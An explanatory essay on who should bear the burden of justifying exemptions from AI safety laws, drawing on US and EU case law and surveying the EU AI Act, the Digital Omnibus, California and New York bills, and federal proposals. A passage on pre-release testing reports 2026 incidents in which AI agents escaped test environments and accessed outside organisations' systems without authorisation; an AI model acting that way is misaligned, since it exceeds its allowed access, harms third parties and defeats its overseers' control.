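# Who should bear the burden of justifying exemptions from AI safety requirements

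## What does it mean to bear the burden of justifying an exemption?

AI safety requirements are legal duties on companies that build or deploy AI systems, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious accidents. Like most safety law, they come with exemptions, which are rules or decisions that free a party, product or activity from a duty that would otherwise apply. Companies often ask for an exemption because a duty slows them down or because a rival does not have to meet it. Whoever decides on the request usually has incomplete evidence, so much depends on which side has to make the case and which side loses if neither makes it well. Competition law and employment law dealt with versions of this problem long before anyone regulated AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from fields like these.

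Suppose a law requires every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as each law defines them) to test each new model for dangerous abilities for eight weeks before releasing it. One developer asks the regulator to exempt a single model, saying it is a light revision of one that passed in the spring. The regulator is not sure whether to agree.

### What the developer is asking for

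The developer is the claimant, the party that asks for an exemption or relies on one. It wants a waiver, which is an exemption that an authority grants on application, usually to a named party and for a fixed period. The developer could have avoided the tests in several other ways, which are easy to confuse because the result on release day looks much the same.

The law might set a threshold of size, revenue or computing power below which the duty does not apply. If the developer used less computing power than the threshold, it needs no waiver. The law might include a grandfathering clause, which exempts whatever already existed when the rule was made. The spring model could then stay on the market untested, but its revision could not. Or the law might delay the duty's start date, so that no developer has to test yet, regardless of how careful it is.

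A developer qualifies for a safe harbour by meeting conditions stated in law, such as following a published testing standard. In return, it is protected from penalties or liability, or the authorities presume that it complied. This presumption may be rebuttable, meaning that it holds until the other side disproves it. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test products, in some versions with certain rules relaxed. For example, a developer might offer a model to a thousand users while officials watch. Exemptions can also cover whole categories, such as all open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Any of these arrangements can include a sunset clause, which ends the arrangement on a set date unless somebody justifies it again.

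In practice, exemptions differ mainly in when someone has to justify them. A developer seeking a waiver must give an official a reason each time, for a particular model. With a threshold, a grandfathering clause or a delayed start, the legislature weighed the reasons once for all developers, or failed to. Afterwards, a developer only has to point to a date or an amount of computation.

### Production, persuasion, standard and default

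Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a question to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party carrying it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose the developer carries only the burden of production. It submits a list of the changes it has made since the spring and an engineer's account of why they should not matter. That meets its burden, and the regulator must then grant the waiver unless it can show that the changes do matter. If the developer also carries the burden of persuasion, the same submission only gets the request considered, and the developer must still convince the regulator that the changes do not matter.

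The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. The ordinary standard in American civil cases is "preponderance of the evidence". Cardman (2025), in *FLSA Exemptions Don't Require Higher Burden of Proof, Supreme Court Rules*, explains this as more likely true than not, so a party with 50.1% of the evidence on its side wins. "Clear and convincing" evidence must make the claim highly probable. Courts don't attach a number to this standard, but the table below uses 75% to show how the rules would apply to the developer's request.

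| How likely the evidence makes it that the changes are harmless | Developer must persuade, ordinary standard | Developer must persuade, clear and convincing | Regulator must persuade, ordinary standard | Regulator must persuade, clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| 40% | Test | Test | Test | Waiver |
| 50% | Test | Test | Waiver | Waiver |
| 60% | Waiver | Test | Waiver | Waiver |
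| 90% | Waiver | Waiver | Waiver | Waiver |

When the evidence is strong either way, the rules all give the same result. Read strictly, moving the burden of persuasion at the ordinary standard changes the result only in an exact tie. But the table assumes that the regulator can put a number on the evidence. Often there is too little evidence to do that, and then the party with the burden loses. This is rather likely with a request to skip safety tests, because the tests would provide the missing evidence.

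The last setting is the default, the outcome that follows if nobody proves anything or the authority stays silent. Suppose the law gives the regulator thirty days to respond and treats silence after that as consent. The developer is still formally required to justify the waiver, but will get it if an understaffed office never opens the file. A law that places the burden on the claimant can therefore remove most of it by treating silence as consent. If silence counts as refusal instead, the same understaffing keeps the model in testing, however good the application was.

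### Showing that a system is safe, and showing that a duty should not apply

People arguing about AI rules often confuse the question of who must show that a system is safe with that of who must show that a safety duty should not apply.

A law might require developers to file a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This requirement places the burden of showing safety on the developer, but it does not settle what happens when a developer asks for an exemption from filing.

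How far the questions overlap depends on the claimant's reason. If the developer argues that the revised model is as harmless as the old one, its request raises a shorter version of the safety question, and the regulator will want much the same evidence. The developer might argue instead that eight weeks of delay would keep a useful tool out of hospitals or let a foreign rival take the market. Even if it could prove those claims, the regulator would know nothing more about whether the model is dangerous.

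Actual proposals have combined the burden of demonstrating safety with exemptions in different ways. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared 17 proposals and policy documents. It scored whether each one required developers to demonstrate safety, and separately whether it exempted open-source models, large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and military systems. By its scoring, seven of the 17 put the burden of showing safety on developers. One of the seven, a French proposal for revising the EU's AI Act, also exempted all three categories, so the burden would not have applied to most of the systems under debate. Chinese AI policy had no such burden and none of the three exemptions. The institute was a party to this debate, with its own proposal in the table, and its yes-or-no scoring is a crude way to read a law. Still, the French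 and Chinese rows are enough to show that a policy can be strict about demonstrating safety and lax about exemptions, or the reverse.

Arguments from precaution mostly concern the safety question. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists cannot determine how large that risk is. If this is right, a lack of proof of danger does not justify having no rule. The precautionary principle does not by itself settle who must prove what when a developer asks for an exception to the rule, although anyone who accepts the principle will probably be reluctant to let doubt count in the developer's favour.

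The two burdens also interact, because exempting a developer from a duty to show that its model is safe shifts that burden back to the regulator. Once the developer in the example has its waiver, it can release the model without showing that it is safe. If the regulator becomes worried in the summer, it has to show that the model is dangerous, using whatever general powers it has and without the test results.

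### The ordinary legal answer

When a statute contains a prohibition and an exception, courts generally expect the party relying on the exception to prove that it applies. The standard American citation is the US Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Morton Salt Co* (1948). Morton sold its best table salt at $1.60 a case in small lots and at $1.35 to customers who took 50,000 cases in a year. Only five companies, all large retail chains, had bought that much. Federal law forbade charging competing buyers different prices where competition might suffer, but it made an exception for differences that reflected the seller's actual cost savings. The Court held that Morton had to show that its discounts did not exceed its savings, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforced the ban, did not have to disprove it.

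The Court put the burden on Morton. It cited a general rule of interpretation that the burden of proving an exemption "generally rests on one who claims its benefits", and added that another clause of the same statute expressly assigned the burden to the seller. Morton had conceded the point, so the Court was not resolving a live dispute when it wrote that much-quoted sentence. The Commission still had to prove that Morton charged some buyers more than their competitors, and that there was a reasonable possibility of harm to competition.

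In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer claiming an exemption bears only the burden of production or also the burden of persuasion. Knolls, a government contractor, had laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of whom were at least 40 years old. American age discrimination law covers practices that disproportionately harm older workers, even unintentionally, but exempts decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". To claim this exemption, Knolls cited the scores its managers had given employees for performance, flexibility and critical skills.

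The history of the case shows how the burden of persuasion can change an outcome. A jury found for the employees, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court then sent the case back for reconsideration in light of another ruling. This time the same appeals panel asked whether the employer's factors were reasonable, and it ruled for Knolls because the employees had not met their burden of persuading it that the factors were unreasonable. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside and held that an employer relying on the exemption must both produce the evidence and carry the burden of persuasion.

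The Court relied on how the statute was drafted. Congress had placed the exemptions in a separate provision from the prohibitions and had worded them to cover conduct "otherwise prohibited". Knolls argued that the phrase "other than age" merely filled out the definition of the offence, which the employees would have had to prove. The Court did not accept this, but the argument shows that the placement of a phrase can affect who bears the burden of proof. "Test every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power" and "test every model, except those trained with less" cover practically the same models. Under the reasoning in *Meacham*, a court would be inclined to make the regulator prove the amount of computing power under the first wording and the developer prove it under the second.

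The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009), adopted in 2002 and consolidated in 2009, governs how authorities and courts enforce the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. Under Article 2, whoever alleges an infringement must prove it, and a firm that claims an exemption from the ban must prove that it meets the conditions. *Reinvigorating the Role of Article 101(3) Under Regulation 1/2003* sets out four conditions, all of which the firm must prove: the agreement must create efficiencies, consumers must get a share of the benefit, the restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the agreement must not eliminate competition.

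This regulation also shows how a legislature can change the default while leaving the burden on the party claiming the exemption. Under the older European system, firms notified their agreements to the European Commission, which alone could grant an individual exemption. The Council replaced this with what recital 4, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2003/1*, calls a "directly applicable exception system". An agreement's legality now depends from the start on whether it meets the four conditions, and no prior decision is needed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) accordingly treat the exemption as a defence that a firm raises when accused.

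Transfer that to the AI example and the developer would stop applying for waivers. It would decide for itself that its revision met the conditions, release the model, and have to prove its case only if the regulator came asking. The burden of persuasion would not have moved an inch. The proving would come after release instead of before it, though, and nobody would ever examine a good many of the claims. For a price-fixing agreement, which an authority can later undo and fine, that may be tolerable. It is less obviously so for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. (The Commission consulted the public on changes to the regulation between July and October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*.)

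### Where that answer runs out

The word "generally" in *Morton Salt* mattered five years later in *Automatic Canteen Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), when the US Supreme Court considered a buyer accused under the same statute of obtaining unlawfully low prices. The Court held that proof that the buyer knew it paid less than others was not enough to require it to produce evidence that the prices were justified. A plausible reason to treat buyers and sellers differently is that a buyer does not keep the seller's accounts.

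Courts also need not read an exemption narrowly just because the claimant bears the burden of justifying it. The US Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2018) concerned service advisors at a car dealership, who meet customers and sell them repairs. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, exempts any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" who mainly sells or services cars. The Labor Department had excluded service advisors from this exemption in 1970, accepted in 1978 that they could qualify, and excluded them again in 2011. The appeals court sided with the advisors, partly on the principle that courts should read exemptions from the Act narrowly.

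The Supreme Court rejected the principle by five votes to four. It reasoned that nothing in the text called for a narrow reading, so the exemption should get a fair one, and that on a fair reading it covered the advisors. The majority counted over two dozen exemptions in one subsection and called them "as much a part of the FLSA's purpose as the overtime-pay requirement" (quoted in Ohio Employer Law Blog, 2018). The Congressional Research Service's *No Overtime for Auto Service Advisors after Court's "Fair Reading"* (2018) describes the decision as notable more for this approach to interpreting the Act than for its effect on a small group of employees.

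Proving the facts is thus separate from interpreting the exemption. If an AI law exempted "minor revisions", the developer might well have to prove what it had changed. The court would decide what counts as "minor", and a court following *Encino* would not start by favoring a narrow reading of the exemption for the sake of safety.

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court limited how strong an employer's proof must be under the same Act. Sales representatives for a food distributor sued for overtime pay, and the company answered that they were exempt as outside salesmen. The trial court required the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a standard only one federal appeals court imposed, and found that it had not. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the ordinary standard applies and sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the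 company might still lose under it. The employer must still prove the exemption, but the importance of the worker's right does not raise the standard of proof.

The Court explained that courts depart from the ordinary standard of proof in three main situations: when a statute sets a higher one, when the Constitution requires it, and in rare cases when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship. The workers had pointed out that employers control much of the evidence. The Court answered that this is also true in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies.

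These decisions don't tell a legislature what to enact for AI, because they interpret statutes that a legislature had already written, as the judges themselves stressed. When employers' groups complained in *Meacham* that the burden would make cases costlier to defend, the US Supreme Court agreed but directed them to Congress, "which set the balance where it is". In *E.M.D. Sales* the Court declined to "choose sides in a policy debate". Someone drafting an AI law has to choose a side. Congress can set a higher standard of proof, and has done so for some whistleblower retaliation claims under the Act at issue in *E.M.D. Sales*. Kalintiri, in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden in Article 101 TFEU Cases*, similarly argues that the allocation of a burden in European competition law reflects policy choices and concerns about efficiency and fairness, and can decide how a case ends.

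The court cases also differ from the AI example in whom a mistake harms. The Court justified the ordinary standard in *E.M.D. Sales* by saying that it lets the two parties share the risk of error roughly equally. That makes sense in a suit over unpaid overtime, where an error costs either the worker or the company money. A mistaken waiver for an AI model could injure people who never took part in the proceeding, while a mistaken refusal could deprive other absent people of something useful. A legislature has to consider both groups, and a rule for dividing risk between two litigants was not designed to account for people outside the case.

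A legislature must also decide what the claimant has to prove before the burden of proof can have any effect. The history recounted in *Morton Salt* illustrates this. Before Congress amended it in 1936, the Clayton Act permitted price differences on account of quantity, and a court had read this to allow discounts even when selling in bulk saved the seller nothing. A House committee concluded that the exception had left the Act's ban on price discrimination close to "a nullity". Assigning the burden of proof to sellers would hardly have helped, because a seller could meet it with two invoices showing that one customer had bought more salt than another.

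## Which exemptions do AI safety rules contain today?

Few real AI rules work like the eight-week example, in which a developer applies for a waiver and waits for an official to decide. Lawmakers have mostly defined exemptions in advance and left each company to work out whether it qualifies. They gave very different reasons for these exemptions, which also differ in who has to prove that they apply, who checks, and when they end.

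### Categories that the EU leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has exemptions of almost every type. It also covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares rules for the most capable models.

Article 2 excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble explains that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and that international law is the better framework for military AI. Neither reason concerns how dangerous the systems are. If a company also sells its military surveillance software to police forces, the use is no longer exclusively military and the Act applies. Nobody has to register or declare a military system, so the question of whether it qualifies would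 arise only if a national authority challenged the supplier. The supplier would then probably have to prove exclusive use, under the ordinary rule that whoever relies on an exception must show that it applies, though the Act doesn't say so. The exclusion has no end date.

The exemption for open-source models is narrower and fits its rationale better. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. According to the preamble, publication already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide. The developer proves that it qualifies by publishing, and anyone can check. It must still have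 a copyright policy and summarise its training data. An open-weight model whose licence forbids some uses may not qualify.

This relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Here the Act has something like the waiver in the example. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that a company whose model exceeds that figure must meet the safety requirements unless the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, grants a waiver. Under Article 52, the developer must submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, to which the Office belongs, rejects the request if they fall short, so the developer carries the burden of persuasion. CSIS points out that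 the Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

### Tests that reached the outside world

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed solely for scientific research. The other, Article 2(8), covers any research, testing or development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. According to the recital behind them, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim is to leave scientific research alone, and product development gets the same treatment. Companies have the Article 2(8) exclusion automatically until release, without applying for it. That timing suits products such as toasters, which can't harm the public before they leave the factory.

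Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that this exemption suits AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) less well. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google then disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

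The Act's text gives good reason to think the exclusion covers these tests. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, separately excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The opening of Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" for this reason and sees no consensus on what the AI Office may do about a model still in testing.

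Companies often use a model internally before they sell it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a company that used an unreleased model for its own research could no longer treat that use as exempt testing. But for general-purpose models, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service, and Apollo acknowledges that this leaves it uncertain how the Act treats internal use.

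The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after an incident in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission could add that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and no company had planned for its agent to leave the test.

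On the wording alone, the companies probably have the stronger argument for a model they never release. The Commission's view is more persuasive for a model that later goes on sale, since its training and testing are plainly part of a product's life cycle. This distinction would create an odd incentive, because a developer could improve its legal position by scrapping the model after an accident.

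Enforcement has so far consisted of asking for information. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The companies would presumably raise the research exclusion as a defence. Gori points to a similar defence in EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Regulators would have to decide whether to accept a company's statement that it did not want the accident or to examine what it did to prevent one.

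The exclusion may protect academic researchers less than it protects companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models or code with their papers, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act. If so, a doctoral student who uploads a small model could lose the exclusion's protection, while a company whose unreleased model breaks into somebody else's servers could keep it.

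### Companies that classify their own systems

The Act's heaviest duties on AI applications fall on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Some tools in these fields do trivial tasks, and Article 6(3) lets a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) conclude that its own system is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. A program that removes duplicate job applications could qualify. The Act always treats systems that profile people in these fields as high-risk, so a program that builds a profile of each applicant could not qualify.

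The provider has to write down its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. In the terms of the previous section, it carries a burden of production, but it has to hand over the assessment only if a national authority asks, and nobody has to approve it. An authority that has sufficient reason to suspect a mistake can evaluate the system itself, and a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties faces fines. But an official has to notice the system before any of this can happen, and the database entry may be the only clue.

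The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for these systems, but the EU's 2026 revision of the Act keeps it, with fewer details to fill in. The revision, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers have also had little official help in judging their own systems. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft when the Omnibus came out in July, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

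### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and narrowed

The biggest exemption in the Omnibus is a delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start for many of these systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit assessment, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, 12 months later than planned.

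The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justified the 16-month delay on the grounds that technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. This is a fair reason for a delay, because a company can hardly follow a standard that does not exist yet. But no company had to show that the missing standards had held it up, so firms that were already prepared got the same extension as firms that had not begun.

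The Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and Council kept only the dates, which is simpler and means that the delay ends unless legislators act again. However, the standards could be ready next year without the duties starting any sooner. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly, so a later start also means that more systems may never have to comply.

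Several smaller changes narrow the duties themselves. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the Omnibus limits this term to systems whose purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The term no longer covers software that only assists users or improves performance, so providers of such software don't need an exemption. Whether a system is covered therefore depends largely on how its provider describes its purpose.

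The Omnibus handles overlapping product laws quite differently. The Commission may switch off particular AI Act requirements where another EU law gives an equivalent level of protection, but it has to identify the products and requirements concerned and ensure that protection does not fall. Here the authority that grants the exemption has to justify it, in a published legal act. Small companies got relief on more general grounds of cost. A simplified way of meeting the duty to have a quality management system, which the Act had reserved for microenterprises, is now open to all small and medium-sized ones. (The Omnibus also tightened the Act in places, for example by banning AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent.)

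### SB 1047 and the exemption that developers could give themselves

California came close to adopting a "limited duty exemption," which each developer would have had to justify for each model. It was in early drafts of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The June 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. The exemption would have lifted these duties and the annual certification of compliance.

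To claim the exemption, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer had to allow for a safety margin and for changes that others might make to the model after training.

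It is hard to give such an assurance about a model that does not exist yet, so the bill let developers compare a planned model with an existing one. The planned model qualified if it would be no more capable in general than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had the exemption. Each model in a chain of such comparisons was supposed to be no more capable than the one before, but this depended on forecasts, and errors could add up until a more capable model qualified. If a model did not qualify before training, its developer could test it afterwards and claim the exemption then.

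The developer decided for itself whether it qualified for the exemption, without anybody's approval. It had to send its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. The Division could publish summaries and advise the state's attorney general, who could sue. EU competition law also uses self-assessment, but the bill was more forgiving about mistakes. A developer that made an error in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. An exemption gave no protection if it was "unreasonable", for instance if the developer had overlooked a risk that a comparable developer or a standards body had already identified.

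Industry opponents objected that nobody could vouch for the abilities of an untrained model, let alone for what others might later do to it. This especially worried developers of open-weight models, who cannot control later changes. The threat of perjury added to the concern, because an honest engineer might fear prosecution over a wrong forecast. The June draft had already softened the requirement. Earlier wording had required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and the new text added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

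California legislators removed the exemption before they passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Removing the exemption made the bill simpler but in one respect stricter, because a developer above the threshold could no longer argue that its particular model was harmless.

### Size thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws that followed require much less and use thresholds to determine which developers must comply. The usual reasoning is that the largest models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities and that the largest companies can best afford to comply. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has two tiers, as Kodama and Chen explain. A developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. If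 it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A start-up with little revenue that borrowed money to train an equally powerful model would be exempt from this second set of requirements.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. An earlier version also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. CSIS links that clause to the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that legislators dropped it because other techniques might produce small, powerful models just as well. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure and is also aimed at large frontier developers, but it requires them to have outside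 experts evaluate their models, a requirement that California and New York both considered and removed.

Developers don't have to argue for these exemptions. The thresholds are part of the definition of who is covered, so under *Meacham* a state would probably have to prove that a company had reached them. The state could easily establish revenue from the company's accounts, but usually only the developer knows how much computing it used, and companies often keep this secret. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the states' threshold of 10^26 in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU would treat those fifteen as posing systemic risk, but the states would not. Outsiders can estimate the computing used for only some models, so the real numbers are probably higher.

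Thresholds can become outdated, but they don't expire. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that a focus on the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test. A draft of the bill would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision. CSIS notes that the frameworks generally allow for updating the computing threshold. Until someone updates it, developers below it don't have to explain why they should be exempt.

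### The federal test that nobody has to take

At the federal level, AI developers were exempted before any requirement took effect. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House considered requiring a review of the most capable systems. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe", which would have put the burden of proving safety on developers. But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June only set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies may give the government access to a model before release, according to CSIS.

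In August the administration showed companies a framework for this testing, which concentrates on cybersecurity. It would exempt open-weight models, according to three people quoted anonymously by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Reports differ on which ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the exemption as applying to open models in general, and mention Chinese developers among those behind the recent surge in such models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes it as covering open-weight models made by American companies, in which case Chinese models might still be reviewed. Outsiders cannot check which account is right, because the White House had not published the framework and, according to Hess, had no plans to.

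The reason for the exemption is also unclear. Dahlkamp and colleagues observe that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That would be a sensible reason to test them less, but they do not attribute it to the White House. They also describe an administration anxious not to lose a technological race to Beijing, an argument that needs separate treatment. Strictly speaking, the exemption is not yet one, because companies may refuse the test. It could become one if Congress made the testing compulsory and copied the framework's scope. The law would then contain a category whose boundaries and reasons nobody had defended in public.

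### Proposals to override state laws

Federal override of state law (preemption) would exempt developers from many state duties at once. Its supporters argue that differing state laws are costly and slow American companies down. In 2025 Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December an executive order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, where the government at least has to persuade a judge that a particular law is invalid.

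The 2026 proposals offered something in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, but the three-year limit would work as a sunset clause.

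*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to override state AI laws and give developers a federal duty to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Developers would be freed from their state duties without having to show that any of those duties did harm, and they could release a model unless the government blocked it. The senators were still discussing how much power the government would have and had not published a text. Cruz also sponsors a separate bill, the SANDBOX Act, under which companies could apply for waivers from federal rules.

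The talks had stalled by the end of September, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The state laws still stood in early December. Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the election results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

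| Exemption | Reason given | Who must prove that it applies | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: military and national security | Member states' responsibility; international law | Probably the supplier, if challenged | National authorities, if a case arises | No end date |
| EU: testing before release | Freedom to research and develop | Unsettled | AI Office, which is asking for information | On release, or earlier on the Commission's view |
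| EU: open-source models | Publication provides transparency | Developer, by publishing | AI Office; anyone can look | When the model poses systemic risk |
| EU: waiver from systemic-risk duties | The model is an exception | Developer, before a decision | Commission | No fixed date |
| EU: Article 6(3) | Some tools do minor tasks | Provider, in its own records | National authorities, on request | When the system no longer fits the conditions |
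| EU: postponed high-risk duties | Late standards and authorities | Nobody | Nobody | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California and New York: size thresholds | Largest models and companies matter most | Probably the state must prove that a developer is covered | State authorities | When the developer crosses the threshold |
| California: SB 1047 drafts (never law) | The model lacks hazardous capabilities | Developer, under penalty of perjury | Frontier Model Division and attorney general | If the claim proved unreasonable |
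| US: open-weight models in voluntary testing | Not published | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown |
| US: House draft to override state laws | Costs of a patchwork | Nobody | Congress | After three years |

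## Should the claimant or the regulator carry the burden?

Several exemptions in today's AI rules require no proof from anyone, and a legislature could change that. Courts usually put the burden on whoever relies on an exception, but a legislature needs its own reasons to do the same. People who want the claimant to carry the burden usually give five reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Five reasons to put it on the claimant

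The most familiar reason for placing the burden on the claimant is that a developer knows its own system best. It has the training records, the engineers and the test results, and the regulator starts with none of them. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that developers will have more resources, more expertise and better access to new models than any independent auditor. Even critics of precaution accept some of this. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who warns that shifting the burden can lead to overregulation but still supports the shift because the party proposing an activity can best generate the information.

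That is a good argument for a burden of production, but not for a burden of persuasion, because a developer can know more than anyone else and still not know enough. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that AI systems may have abilities their own creators are unaware of. Developers can also choose what to share. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that test results from only before, or only after, a company adds its safeguards can mislead. So the regulator has to decide which results it wants to see. It also has to decide what counts as dangerous, which developers now mostly decide for themselves. Singhal (2026) observes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that they write the thresholds against which they test their own models. Finally, a developer's knowledge advantage covers only its own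 system. If it wants a waiver because a foreign rival is about to overtake it, a government with an intelligence service may well know more about the rival.

A claimant with a product to sell also has a motive to pay for the evidence, because it gains from the exemption. That motive is much weaker for a university group that wants to give away a model for diagnosing rare diseases. Most of the benefit would go to strangers, so the group might drop a good request rather than pay to prove it. Officials have a motive to refuse requests, because the public will blame them for an accident they allowed but hardly ever for blocking a useful product. If the claimant carries the burden, a timid official can refuse and say only that the evidence fell short, which is a reason to require written explanations of refusals.

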